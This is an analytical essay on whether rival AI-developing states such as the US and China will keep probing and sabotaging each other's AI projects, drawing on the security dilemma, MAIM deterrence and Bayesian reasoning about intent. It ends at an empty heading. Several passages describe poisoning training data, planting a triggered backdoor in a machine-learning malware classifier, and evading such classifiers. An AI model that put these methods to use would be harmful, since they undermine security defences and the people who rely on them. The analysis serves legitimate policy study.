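# Persistent low-level cyber conflict between rival AI-developing states

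## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Low-level cyber conflict is a series of hostile operations that states conduct against each other through computer networks, with effects short of an armed attack. Researchers already regard something like it as normal. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), adversaries in cyber conflict are in constant contact, with few if any pauses, and mostly use their capabilities below the level of armed conflict.

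A narrower claim concerns states that compete to build artificial intelligence, above all the United States and China. Both have frontier AI projects, meaning efforts by a company or a state to build AI at or near the most capable level, along with the data centres, staff and models involved. The claim is that such rivals will almost continuously probe each other's networks (scan them and try to get in, successfully or not) and disrupt each other's work, even if neither seeks a decisive capability. A decisive capability is an AI capability that would let one state dominate its rivals despite their best resistance.

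The reasoning runs in five steps:

1. A state cannot read its rival's intentions.
2. It enters the rival's networks, either to find out or to have something ready in case the answer is bad.
3. Disruption is cheap enough, and easy enough to deny, to be tempting.
4. The rival retaliates.
5. The exchange continues, and both sides keep it below the level of war.

The first step is plausible in the case of AI. Intelligence agencies can count missiles and planes, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that AI cannot be counted so easily. Assessments of what AI can do are also often wrong, so governments are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power. The second step has an operational basis. Buchanan explains in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that a state that wants the option of attacking a network later has to start work inside it well in advance.

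The third step is more open to doubt. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that sabotaging an AI project would be relatively easy. They use this to support their proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals answer a bid for AI dominance with sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar world of mutual sabotage but admits considerable uncertainty about whether it is likely or would be stable. The general record of cyber operations also gives some reason for caution. In *Artificial intelligence and the risk of strategic cyberattack*, Sulmeyer observes that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, which have rarely been broad, lasting and strategic.

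Steps 3 and 4 are also in tension. If an attacker can deny an operation so well that it expects no consequences, the victim may not know whom to punish. For the chain to hold, there must be enough doubt about who is responsible to tempt the attacker, but the victim must still be confident enough to respond. The chain therefore depends heavily on attribution, the work of finding out who carried out an operation and on whose orders.

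The fifth step at least has a track record. States have typically calibrated their operations to stay below the threshold of serious escalation, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. It is less clear whether they would keep doing so in a contest over AI. A sceptical Lawfare analysis of the US military's policy of constant cyber operations distinguishes rivals who want a balanced equilibrium from rivals who want dominance, and only the first kind give much reason to expect stability.

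A sequence of five steps can be fairly implausible even when each step is plausible. If each has an 80% chance of happening given the ones before it, all five will happen about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is a reason to examine the steps separately.

### Four uses of one break-in

People use "cyberattack" for everything from copying a file to wrecking a power station. Judging the claim requires more precise terms, which an invented example can help explain.

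Suppose a company's data centre is three weeks into a training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. A rival state's intelligence service steals the password of an engineer who manages both the centre's computers and its cooling controls.

The service might use that password for **cyber espionage**, which means copying information without damaging or altering the system. The intruders would read the training schedule and the staff's messages, and perhaps copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The training run would continue unaffected.

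Or they might turn to **pre-positioning**, which means gaining and keeping access to a network in order to disrupt it later. They work out which controller drives which pump and create a hidden account in case the engineer changes her password, but they don't disrupt anything yet.

**Disruption** begins when intruders use their access to stop, slow or corrupt the system's work. They might turn down the cooling, which makes the chips slow down to avoid overheating. A quieter method is to tamper with the training data so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even without interference, which makes this tampering somewhat harder to detect. The company's engineers may mistake the sabotage for a bug and spend a month looking for it.

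**Destruction** goes further and causes harm that a restart or a restored file cannot undo. For example, the intruders stop the pumps and silence the alarms at the same time, so the chips burn out, or they erase the model and every backup. Sabotage is the broader word for deliberately disrupting or damaging a rival's technical programme, including by means other than hacking, such as bribing a technician.

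One stolen password could give an attacker the access needed for all four. Real cases partly support this. Attackers have used "wiper" software, which erases data, against the oil company Aramco, Sony and the Sands casino business, and Buchanan notes that each of those operations needed no more access than an intrusion with defensive aims would. Spies can also cause damage by mistake. Buchanan told Sebenius (2017) about a 2012 internet outage in Syria that, according to the former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, resulted from an espionage operation that went wrong.

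However, spies who have access to a system are not always able to sabotage it. Erasing files takes little skill, but doing precise damage to a particular cooling plant takes reconnaissance, tailored code, and sometimes rehearsal on a replica of the target. The intruders who copied the staff's messages in week three may be months away from being able to burn out a single chip. The engineer who finds the hidden account cannot easily tell how far along they are.

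### The threshold of armed attack

Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves a state's right to use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs against it, but the Charter does not define "armed attack". In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice reserved the term for the gravest uses of force, identified by their scale and effects. A state can therefore suffer an unlawful use of force and still have no right to reply with force, although the United States rejects this gap and holds that any unlawful use of force may trigger self-defence. The *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding study by legal experts, applies the court's test to cyber operations. Under its reading, an operation that kills or injures a number of people, or does significant physical damage, would qualify as an armed attack, while espionage or a brief interruption of non-essential services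 would not. The manual records disagreement among its experts over whether Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, qualified, and over operations that cause grave economic harm without physical damage. At the invented data centre, the copied messages and the hidden account fall below the threshold, and a night of weak cooling almost certainly does too. Whether burning out a hall of chips would reach it is arguable. An operation below the threshold may still be illegal, and the victim may have lawful ways to respond without force.

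### The security dilemma

The claim rests on the security dilemma, which John Herz named in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups living side by side under no common authority have to worry about attack, so each gathers power to protect itself. Even if none of them is an aggressor, this makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the standard statement of the idea that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. His example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that large inevitably threatened any country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade. The British saw Germany's new navy as directed against them, and often overlooked that their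 own navy could already cut off German trade.

According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends mostly on how much a state would suffer if it held back and its rival did not. A state that can withstand that harm has time to wait for clear evidence. Americans disagreed about the extent of this harm when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country could live safely with a Russian lead, while supporters thought such a lead made catastrophe almost certain. People disagree about AI in much the same way. A government can wait if coming second would mean a few poor years for its software industry, but not if it would mean permanent subjection.

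Jervis then asked when one state's gain in security has to be another's loss. He found that two variables matter most: whether offence or defence has the advantage, and whether observers can tell offensive measures from defensive ones. Together they give four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive measures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: states that only want safety behave like aggressors | A security dilemma, but states' security needs may be compatible |
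| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; states get some warning | Doubly stable |

Cyber operations seem to belong in the top row because, after a break-in, offensive and defensive intentions are all but impossible to distinguish and can change overnight, according to Modern War Institute's *Ben Buchanan, The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. But much cyber defence involves no intrusion. A company that patches its software and guards its passwords is building the equivalent of Jervis's fort, which keeps others out but cannot be used to attack. Even such defences can cause alarm in special cases. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that mere rumours of a state hardening its data centres could make rivals fear a bid for dominance.

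The column, whether offence or defence has the advantage, is harder to settle. Buchanan accepts, like most policymakers, that the attacker has a notable advantage in cyberspace, though Kello (2017), in *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, says scholars increasingly debate this. Part of the difficulty is that Jervis was writing about armies taking territory, and no one has taken territory through a cyber intrusion. For him, offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own.

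His more detailed questions apply better to cyber conflict. He asked whether a dollar of defence can offset a dollar of offence, which bears on arms races, and whether a state with given forces does better by striking first, which bears on crises. Cheap intrusion tools and expensive defences would give the attacker the advantage in spending. The case for striking first looks weaker, because the rival's hackers can still reply after a data centre is wrecked. If that is right, the theory fits a long, low-level exchange better than a sudden all-out attack. The exception would be a government convinced that its rival is months from a decisive capability, because waiting would also be dangerous.

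### Three versions of the claim

The claim that rival AI-developing states will fight constantly in cyberspace may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The most modest version of the claim is that rivals will continually spy on each other's AI work. Evidence for it would be intrusions or attempted intrusions at AI companies, data centres and chip suppliers that recur over years and that investigators can trace to the rival state. This standard is not hard to meet. Buchanan remarks that all nations spy and all nations know it, and it would be surprising if they made an exception for AI.

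A second version of the claim adds that the rival states will continually disrupt each other's work. Stolen files don't establish this, and neither does pre-positioning, which is only preparation for disruption. The evidence has to show an effect, such as a stopped training run or corrupted data, that a cyber operation caused it, and that the rival government was behind the operation. It also has to show that both sides do this repeatedly. Public accusations often fall short of this standard. In August 2026, after US authorities seized internet domains that they tied to Chinese state hackers, Beijing rejected the charge and accused the United States of pre-positioning against China's national time service, as Feng (2026) reported in *China rejects US cyber smear* for the state-run Global Times.

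A company whose model came out mediocre may never learn that someone tampered with it, so a lack of public cases is weaker evidence against the claim than it would be if the claim were about bombing. But it isn't evidence for the claim either, because there would also be no public cases if nobody were sabotaging anything.

The most demanding version of the claim is that rivals will do these things because of AI. This could mean that competition over AI motivates them, or that they use AI as a tool. Just Security expects highly autonomous AI agents to reduce the time and labour that an attack takes. If that leads to more attacks on ports, hospitals and AI laboratories alike, then AI has caused more conflict without competition over AI being the reason.

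The five-step chain depends on AI being the motive for the attacks. Its defenders would need to show that AI projects attract more hostile activity than other valuable targets, or that operations rise and fall more closely with developments in AI than with tension over trade or Taiwan. Documents or testimony giving the attackers' reasons would be stronger evidence. An increase in hacking between the United States and China would not be enough, because the two countries were hacking each other long before either had a frontier AI project.

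### Belief as the cause

The claim is supposed to hold whether or not either side is pursuing a decisive capability. The cause of the conflict would therefore be what each state thinks its rival is building, rather than what the rival is actually building.

The move has good theoretical support. Jervis wrote that leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, which can differ from the vulnerability they have. Writers on AI deterrence reason in the same way. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state should expect to lose its project if any rival *believes* the risk unacceptable. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that one side could mistake normal activity for a threat and carry out needless sabotage. If the company at the data centre by the reservoir were training a translation system, analysts abroad might see only a heavy draw of electricity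 and new guards at the gate, and advise their government to act. The translation system would then suffer just as a real bid for dominance would. A real bid that nobody abroad suspected would meet no such response.

The claim depends on what officials believed at the time, so showing that neither country ever had a programme aimed at dominance would not refute it. The evidence for those beliefs has to come from sources other than the operations themselves, such as intelligence assessments or testimony. Otherwise the argument is circular, because the attacks are the only evidence for the fear that is supposed to explain them.

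"Regardless" is also too strong if taken literally. A real programme needs chips, electricity and staff, and these leave signs that shape what a rival believes. The defensible reading is that conflict *can* start without such a programme, though it may be more likely with one.

Finally, a government might disrupt a rival's AI work because it wants the lead for itself, not because it is afraid. Its intrusions could look identical to those of a frightened government, but reassuring it about one's intentions would not stop them. Jervis thought that people who take the security dilemma seriously risk mistaking an aggressor for a frightened defender, and he partly blamed this mistake for British policy towards Hitler.

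## Reading a rival's intentions, and why spying to find out causes alarm

Frontier AI projects are hard to hide. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that their data centres are too large and give off too much heat for a state to put them underground easily. A foreign analyst can use satellite photographs, trade records and electricity data to make a fair estimate of how many chips a rival has and how quickly that number is growing.

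None of this shows what the chips are for. The same processors can train a translation system in March, help design weapons in June and answer customers' questions for the rest of the year. These uses differ in the software, the data and the instructions given to staff, which satellite images don't show. Nuclear weapons were easier in this respect, because an analyst counting missile silos knew they had a military purpose.

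In AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold, a critic of MAIM, describes two possible mistakes. In the first, the United States sees China stockpiling high-end chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. American officials activate their sabotage plans, and China retaliates. In the second, American agencies overlook a powerful new model architecture, and China reaches superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain) without opposition. The claim about low-level conflict depends mainly on false alarms like the first, but the two errors are linked, because a government terrified of missing a real bid for dominance will act on weaker evidence.

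### Four obstacles to watching a rival

Arnold thinks that the United States and China would struggle to follow each other's progress even with good intelligence services, and he gives four reasons.

The easiest measures of AI progress to track may be the wrong ones. Analysts can follow computing power, chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, new architectures and more efficient use of data, which leave no physical trace. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and infrastructure than American companies were using for frontier models, and its developers partly credited advances in algorithm design. The release shocked financial markets, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

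The DeepSeek example supports a fairly limited conclusion. Observers misjudged how much a rival could do with its hardware, which is different from misjudging its intentions. The surprise was also largely about cost, and DeepSeek had not overtaken its competitors. Foreign governments learned of the advance because the company announced it, and a state secretly seeking dominance would presumably not disclose its progress.

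AI progress may also be too fast for intelligence services to follow. They need time to collect evidence, interpret it and persuade a government to act, and Arnold worries that a breakthrough could be over before they finish. In the extreme case, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a fast takeoff, the decisive period lasts minutes, hours or days. A government that believes this is possible has little reason to wait for better information when it sees something worrying. A rival that realizes this may consider striking first.

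There are also many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs developing frontier models, each partly decentralised, and several more in allied countries. He thinks China still has the easier task, because security at Western labs is lax while China's government faces few limits on how it hunts for spies at home. The United States has one advantage in that leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models for anyone to download, but a published model doesn't show what a company is training now. If Arnold is right about this imbalance, Washington would have to guess more than Beijing and would be more prone to false alarms.

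Arnold's last concern is spying, the obvious way to learn a rival's intentions. A state that steals documents to learn how close its rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so the target has reason to treat monitoring as theft. The target will respond with more secrecy, and perhaps with false information that understates its progress, which makes further spying more necessary but less reliable. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly gave each other some leeway to spy, but Arnold notes that botched missions still sometimes brought them close to a dangerous escalation. It is unclear whether the United States and China would be as tolerant of spying on AI.

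### Would automated AI research be visible?

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they see these as dangers of any race to superintelligence rather than faults in MAIM, which Hendrycks helped devise.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the problem of speed by arguing that the most dangerous development would take a while. This is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and each generation designs the next. David Abecassis, another critic, argued that a recursion could finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time to disrupt it. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a co-author of the MAIM proposal also claimed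 that a recursion, with thousands of AIs doing fully automated research, would be "discernible" to other states.

The evidence available in 2026 supports the claim about time better than the claim about detection. Automation of AI research has so far been incremental. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, although people still supervised the work and the company's own models made the ratings. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher and stated that people still set its research priorities. These changes are quick, but they take months and years rather than days. This evidence does not show how fast research would move once people were no longer involved at all.

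Detection is more doubtful. Outsiders know these figures because the companies published them. A government running a secret recursion would publish nothing, and its data centre might look much like one that runs coding assistants for paying customers, since both contain many chips running AI models around the clock. There is also no obvious moment to raise the alarm. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem". A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI progress comes in small steps, and no single step clearly calls for a response. An observer who decided that 26% was tolerable would have to decide again at 40% and at 70%.

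A state with access to the lab's own records would have a much better chance of noticing. Hendrycks and Khoja think well-resourced states can get this access because most labs have such poor security. They add that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI development. That is probably true, but it means the best reply to the observability problem relies on the states having broken into each other's networks.

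### What an observer can learn from a new data centre

A hypothetical example shows why evidence from outside leaves so much doubt. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is seeking dominance and a 95% chance that the rival's AI programme is purely commercial. Its satellites then photograph a huge new data centre. A rival seeking dominance would build one 90% of the time, but a commercially minded rival would build one 60% of the time, because huge data centres are good for business.

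Imagine 1,000 rivals who fit this description. Fifty of them seek dominance, and 45 of those build a huge data centre. The other 950 are commercial, and 570 of those build one. So out of 615 huge data centres, only 45 belong to a rival seeking dominance. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(dominance | data centre) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.615 ≈ 7.3%

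The government has discovered an enormous and alarming building, and its estimate should rise by about two percentage points.

The estimate moves little because the data centre is only 1.5 times as likely under the alarming explanation as under the innocent one (90% divided by 60%). To raise the estimate from 5% to even odds, that ratio would have to be 19. Eight independent signs as strong as the data centre would be enough. But a large order for chips, a new power line and a new data centre are not independent signs, because anyone building a data centre needs the other two, so an analyst who counts them separately will overstate the evidence.

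Finding no data centre is more informative in this example. Only 5 of the 50 rivals seeking dominance would fail to build one, compared with 380 of the 950 commercial rivals. A government that looked carefully and found nothing should lower its estimate from 5% to about 1.3%. However, if better algorithms allow a state to bid for dominance without a huge data centre, as cases like DeepSeek suggest they might, the 90% figure is too high and finding nothing is less reassuring.

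A great deal also depends on where the observer starts. An official who thought the chance was 40% before seeing the photograph should think it is 50% afterwards. So two officials can look at the same picture, both reason correctly, and still disagree about whether they face an emergency. (Whether 7.3% is enough to act on is a separate question, which depends on the stakes.)

Evidence from inside the rival state can be far stronger. Suppose spies find a secret order reserving the new model for military use, and suppose such an order would exist in 50% of the cases where the rival seeks dominance but only 1% of the cases where its aims are commercial. Finding the order would raise the estimated probability that the rival seeks dominance from 7.3% to about 80%. A single document on the rival's network can therefore be stronger evidence of its intentions than years of satellite photographs.

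### The cybersecurity dilemma

States have reasons to break into a rival's networks besides learning its intentions. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Buchanan argues that two states that mean each other no harm, but do not trust each other, will often find it prudent to enter each other's networks. He first considers what an attacker needs, then what a defender needs, and finally what the victim sees.

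A country can build missiles at home and decide later where to point them, but it has to tailor most serious cyber capabilities to a particular target from inside the target's network. The US military calls this preparation "operational preparation of the environment". *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020), a study of how a crisis between the United States and China might escalate, gives several examples. Stuxnet followed months if not years of reconnaissance in Iranian networks, and the code would have been useless against North Korean centrifuges. The hackers who cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 had also spent a long time learning the systems involved. Attacks that need no such preparation tend to be weak. Iranian hackers did not have to get inside American banks' networks to disrupt their services in 2012, but they did little damage.

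Even a state that only wants the option of retaliating, and hopes never to use it, almost certainly has to start preparing before a crisis begins.

Defenders also have reasons to break in, which is the less familiar part of the argument. Buchanan describes a case from the documents that Edward Snowden leaked, in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) was trying to protect American networks from a group of Chinese hackers it called BYZANTINE CANDOR. The agency's defenders asked its hackers for help. The NSA's hackers got into five of the computers from which the Chinese group worked and found its source code, its new tools and information about its future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. The NSA could then use this information to recognise and block the group's intrusions.

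Buchanan thinks that other states probably need such break-ins more than a superpower does. The United States and its partners can watch a great deal of traffic passing through the internet's main routers and switches because telecommunications companies cooperate with them. A state without that access has to get its warnings from inside its rivals' networks.

A victim who finds an intruder has some clues to what the intruder wants, but Buchanan and Cunningham regard none of them as reliable. Someone inside a system that controls machinery is less likely to be looking for secrets. A sudden rise in communication between the hackers and their hidden code may mean that an attack is near, though communication also rises when spies are copying files. The intruder's purpose can change without any sign that the victim would notice, and some evidence suggests that the 2015 operation in Ukraine began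 as espionage.

The intruder also can't reassure the victim by explaining its intentions. Admitting to the break-in would help the victim shut it out. Even if the intruder promised to do nothing but read files, the victim would have no reason to believe the promise will last, because the same access would let the intruder do more if it changed its mind.

At the hypothetical data centre, the rival's hackers might use the engineer's password only to check whether the model in training is part of a bid for dominance, perhaps hoping to confirm that they have nothing to fear. The company's security staff would still discover that a hostile government could switch off the pumps.

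American officials have reacted with alarm to such discoveries before. In 1998, during a period of tension with Iraq, hackers got into the US military's logistics and communications networks in what became known as Solar Sunrise. The general responsible for information operations worried that disabling one part of the system could delay a deployment. Parts of the government were already preparing a response when investigators traced the intrusion to three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. In Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions in 1998 and 1999, the hackers were Russian. The deputy defence secretary told Congress's intelligence committees that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war", and the United States responded by hacking into Russian computers to find out more.

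Buchanan and Cunningham suggest some reasons why leaders would assume the worst in a crisis. Leaders already distrust the state that helped to cause it, surprise may make them angry, and angry people tend to take more risks. The specialists who know that a certain kind of intrusion is routine may also not be in the room when senior officials decide how to respond.

The dilemma explains repeated intrusion better than disruption. Lawfare's review of Buchanan's book describes a cycle in which states penetrate foreign networks whenever they can but treat intrusions into their own as threats. This fits the second step in the chain well. But an alarmed government can respond by investigating, removing the intruders and improving its defences, so it needs some further reason to disrupt the rival's work.

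A state that discovers an intrusion during a crisis may have less time for milder responses, which is why Buchanan and Cunningham concentrate on crises. They are cautious about the risk of escalation even then, because existing studies found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation, and the United States and China had not had a military crisis since both developed offensive cyber capabilities in the mid-2000s. But they conclude that the risk cannot be dismissed, partly because they found no evidence that China had carefully assessed it, whereas American policy recognised that a rival could mistake espionage for preparation for an attack.

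### Machine learning as a reason to break in sooner

As states come to rely on machine learning for their defences, attackers and defenders may both feel more pressure to enter a rival's networks early. Hoffman (2021) makes this argument in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

A machine-learning defence learns from examples what malicious software, or normal activity on a network, looks like. It can catch attacks that no one has seen before, but it can also learn misleading associations. Researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber studied an antivirus product from the company Cylance and found that it strongly associated certain sequences of characters with harmless files. When they attached these sequences to 384 malicious files, the product classified 84% as harmless. Cylance disputed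 that this was a universal bypass and said it had fixed the flaw soon after learning of it.

An attacker who knows of such a flaw has a great advantage, but finding one is hard. Skylight could draw on public information about a commercial product, but a military network's defences may not be for sale, and testing them from outside might alert the defenders. The best way to learn how the model works may be to steal it, or its training data, from its developers. An attacker with that access can also create a flaw. In one experiment, researchers tampered with 1% of a model's training data, and the model then classified malicious files as benign 97% of the time if the files carried a hidden mark the researchers had chosen. To do this to a real defence, an attacker has to get in before the defence is finished.

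Defenders can patch a hole in ordinary software, but they have to retrain a machine-learning model, and training it to resist one trick can leave it open to another. Hoffman cites work by Tramèr and colleagues, who defeated 13 defences that had appeared to hold up against adaptive attackers. If no model can resist every trick, a defender will want to know which tricks the enemy has prepared, and the best place to find out is the enemy's network.

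An intrusion is more frightening for the victim when the spy copies the model that guards the network than when the spy copies an ordinary document. Besides losing a secret, the owner has to wonder whether the model still protects the network, and may have no quick way to check.

Hoffman presents this as a worst case. He assumes that automated defences will succeed on a large scale and that their known weaknesses will persist, but he does not estimate how likely either is. He does consider two ways the second assumption could fail. If machine-learning security matured, as cryptography did after the 1990s, defenders would have less need to study the enemy's tools in advance, but attackers would have even more reason to break in early and sabotage a model during its development. If the field made no progress at all, attackers could get past the defences without much preparation, but defenders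 would be more desperate for warning and so would still have a reason to break in early.

The attacker's half of the argument has a practical limit, because attackers usually take the easiest route. A stolen password may let them bypass sophisticated defences. If AI labs are as poorly protected as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, spies can read the labs' email without corrupting a training set. The pressure Hoffman describes would build later, after the labs had improved their security.

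It would also affect power grids and ministries as much as AI projects, so it mostly concerns AI as a tool of conflict rather than rivalry over AI as a motive. Attacks on widely reused AI models are a partial exception. Many developers adapt a model that someone else trained, and a backdoor in the original can survive in the adapted versions, so a company that supplies such models would be an especially tempting target.

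### When spying reassures

The Cold War offers some evidence that spying can make states less afraid, since a president who can count the enemy's missiles does not have to prepare for the number he fears. According to the National Security Archive, the American CORONA satellites photographed wide areas from August 1960 to May 1972, and the first successful high-resolution system, GAMBIT-1, began flying in 1963. A declassified file from the NRO, the US agency for spy satellites, quotes President Lyndon Johnson from a May 1967 magazine. He said the satellites "let me know how many missiles the enemy has" and took the guesswork out of a president's most important decisions.

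Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, looked for this effect in data on disputes between pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. If either state had reconnaissance satellites, the pair was significantly less likely to have a dispute with high casualties, and the effect was especially strong if both had them. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Early and Gartzke report that states with satellites were less likely to become the target of a major dispute, even after accounting for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. Such data cannot rule out every other explanation, because only a minority of countries had these satellites and they differed from the rest in many ways. But their explanation is plausible, and it helps to identify when spying calms people down.

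One condition for spying to reduce the fear of a surprise attack is that it works even when the target knows about it. Most spying stops working once the target finds out, but a satellite doesn't. The target can do little to hide from it, or to obstruct it without risking a war. A government planning a surprise attack therefore knows that its victim will probably see the preparations. The potential victim knows this too, so it has less need to strike first.

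Cyber espionage does not meet this condition. As Early and Gartzke observe, a victim who discovers the intrusion fixes the weakness, and the spy loses access. More generally, they argue, a spy who finds a serious flaw in an enemy's defences cannot easily use it to bargain, because the enemy will repair the flaw on hearing about it. The spy is therefore tempted to save it for an attack.

It also helps if both sides can watch each other. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of the Gulf War. Iraq had been buying satellite images from France, but France refused to sell more after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The Soviet Union, which had given Iraq military support, condemned the invasion. This left the United States with a temporary monopoly on satellite reconnaissance, which revealed a great deal about Iraq's capabilities and plans. The United States used this information to help win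 the war, so its surveillance is very unlikely to have reassured Iraq.

Another condition is that the means of spying cannot also be used to do damage. The Soviet Union might have resented the CORONA satellites, but it had no reason to fear that they would disable the missiles they were photographing. A hacker who can read a data centre's files, however, may well be able to shut the data centre down.

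If a bid for AI dominance requires a huge data centre, the United States and China can each look for one by satellite, and each will know that the other is looking. But satellite images show only the scale of a rival's programme. To learn its purpose, a state usually has to get inside the rival's network or recruit someone who works on the programme, unless both sides have agreed to inspections.

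Spying can reassure the government that does it. If its hackers read the staff's messages and find that the mysterious new model is a translation system, that government can relax. But the intrusion will alarm the company that discovers it and the company's own government. If they expected spies, they may also have planted some of the messages. A spying government that knows this will trust reassuring files less and have a reason to steal more.

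## When disrupting a rival's AI work pays under uncertainty

A government that has hacked into a rival's data centre may still not know what the rival is building. It then has to choose between continuing to watch and starting to interfere. A simple rule can show what the choice depends on. The rule is an invented illustration, and real governments may decide quite differently. Disruption pays when

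**pqL + b > c + aR**

The letters have these meanings:

- **p** is the chance that the rival is seeking a decisive capability.
- **q** is the share of that danger that the operation would remove.
- **L** is the loss the government fears if the rival succeeds.
- **b** is the ordinary competitive gain from delaying the rival, whatever the rival's aims.
- **c** is the cost of the operation.
- **a** is the chance that the rival identifies the attacker.
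- **R** is the cost of the retaliation that would follow.

The left side adds up the benefits and the right side adds up the downsides. "Pays" means only that the operation serves the attacker's interests, and it may still be illegal or wrong.

Suppose the government fears losing 1,000 units if the rival's AI work is dangerous, and p is the probability that it is. (The units are arbitrary because only the ratios matter.) Disruption would remove a tenth of the danger, but delaying a harmless rival would bring no gain, so the expected benefit is p × 0.1 × 1,000, or 100p. The government would lose 0.5 units by carrying out the operation and another 4 if the rival identified it and retaliated, which has a 30% chance of happening. The expected loss is therefore 0.5 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.7, and disruption is worthwhile whenever p is above 1.7%.

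| Cost of retaliation (R) | Ordinary gain (b) | Disruption pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 0 | 6.5% |
| 4 | 2 | No minimum: it pays even at p = 0 |

If the loss from retaliation is five times as large, 20 instead of 4, the threshold rises to 6.5%, which is still low. The government in the earlier example started at 5% and reached 7.3% after its satellites photographed a huge data centre. The photograph barely changed its estimate, but changes its decision if retaliation would mean a loss of 20. If the loss would be only 4, the government already had enough reason to interfere before it took the photograph. It would then decide against interfering only if a careful search found no data centre, which would lower its estimate to about 1.3%.

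The last row shows the strict version of the claim that rivals will disrupt each other whether or not either seeks a decisive capability. The competitive gain of 2 exceeds the expected cost of 1.7, so the attacker benefits even if it is certain that the rival's programme is harmless.

The same reasoning would also favor sabotage in jet engines and batteries, where being first is profitable too, yet states seem to steal each other's commercial secrets far more often than they wreck each other's commercial projects. One likely reason is that sabotage tends to expose the intruder. A government that disrupts a training run may lose the access that let it read the rival's files. If that access was worth 3, the government gives up 3.5 in total by disrupting the run, and the threshold rises from zero to 2.7% even with a competitive gain of 2.

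### Repeating the operation

The rule covers a single operation, but the claim is about disruption that lasts for years. Whether a government continues depends partly on how quickly the benefits shrink.

Suppose p is 5%, retaliation causes a loss of 4 units, there is no competitive gain, and each operation removes a tenth of the remaining danger. The first operation is worth 5 units, the second 4.5, and the eleventh about 1.74. The twelfth is worth less than the 1.7 units lost by carrying it out, so the campaign should end after eleven.

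In practice some of the danger would probably return, because a lab can restore its backups and start training again. An operation that delays a lab by a month may be worth repeating every month. But the lab learns from the intrusions it discovers, which makes the next one more expensive and more likely to fail. Disruption will continue if labs recover faster than they improve their security.

The victim should also raise its own estimate of p, because a government willing to wreck a training run seems more likely to want to dominate. Two states that both start slightly below their thresholds could push each other over them after a single operation, or after a bug that one mistakes for an operation.

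### The inputs nobody can measure

Intelligence agencies probably know roughly what an operation costs and how often rivals catch them, although AI may be changing both. A company could roughly estimate what a month's lead over a competitor is worth. The loss from retaliation is harder to estimate because it depends on a decision the rival has not made yet. The estimate also has to include rare disasters. If one retaliation in a hundred grew into a war with a loss of 1,000 units, the average loss from retaliation would rise from 4 units to about 14, and the threshold would rise from 1.7% to 4.7%.

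Nobody can measure the other three inputs. There are no statistics on how often states seek a decisive capability, so p is a judgement. The share of the danger that an operation removes is uncertain because the victim might rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere, as Wildeford and Delaney point out. The loss is the most speculative input, since no state has ever had an AI capability that let it dominate the rest.

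The rule multiplies these three guesses, so their errors multiply too, and the calculation can't show how large those errors are. A government might put the benefit at 5 units. If it has overestimated each of the three quantities by a factor of three, that figure is 27 times too high, and the real benefit is about 0.2, less than the cost of the operation. If it has underestimated each by the same factor, the real benefit is 135, and it should act despite almost any ordinary threat of retaliation.

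### Preventive war and promises nobody can keep

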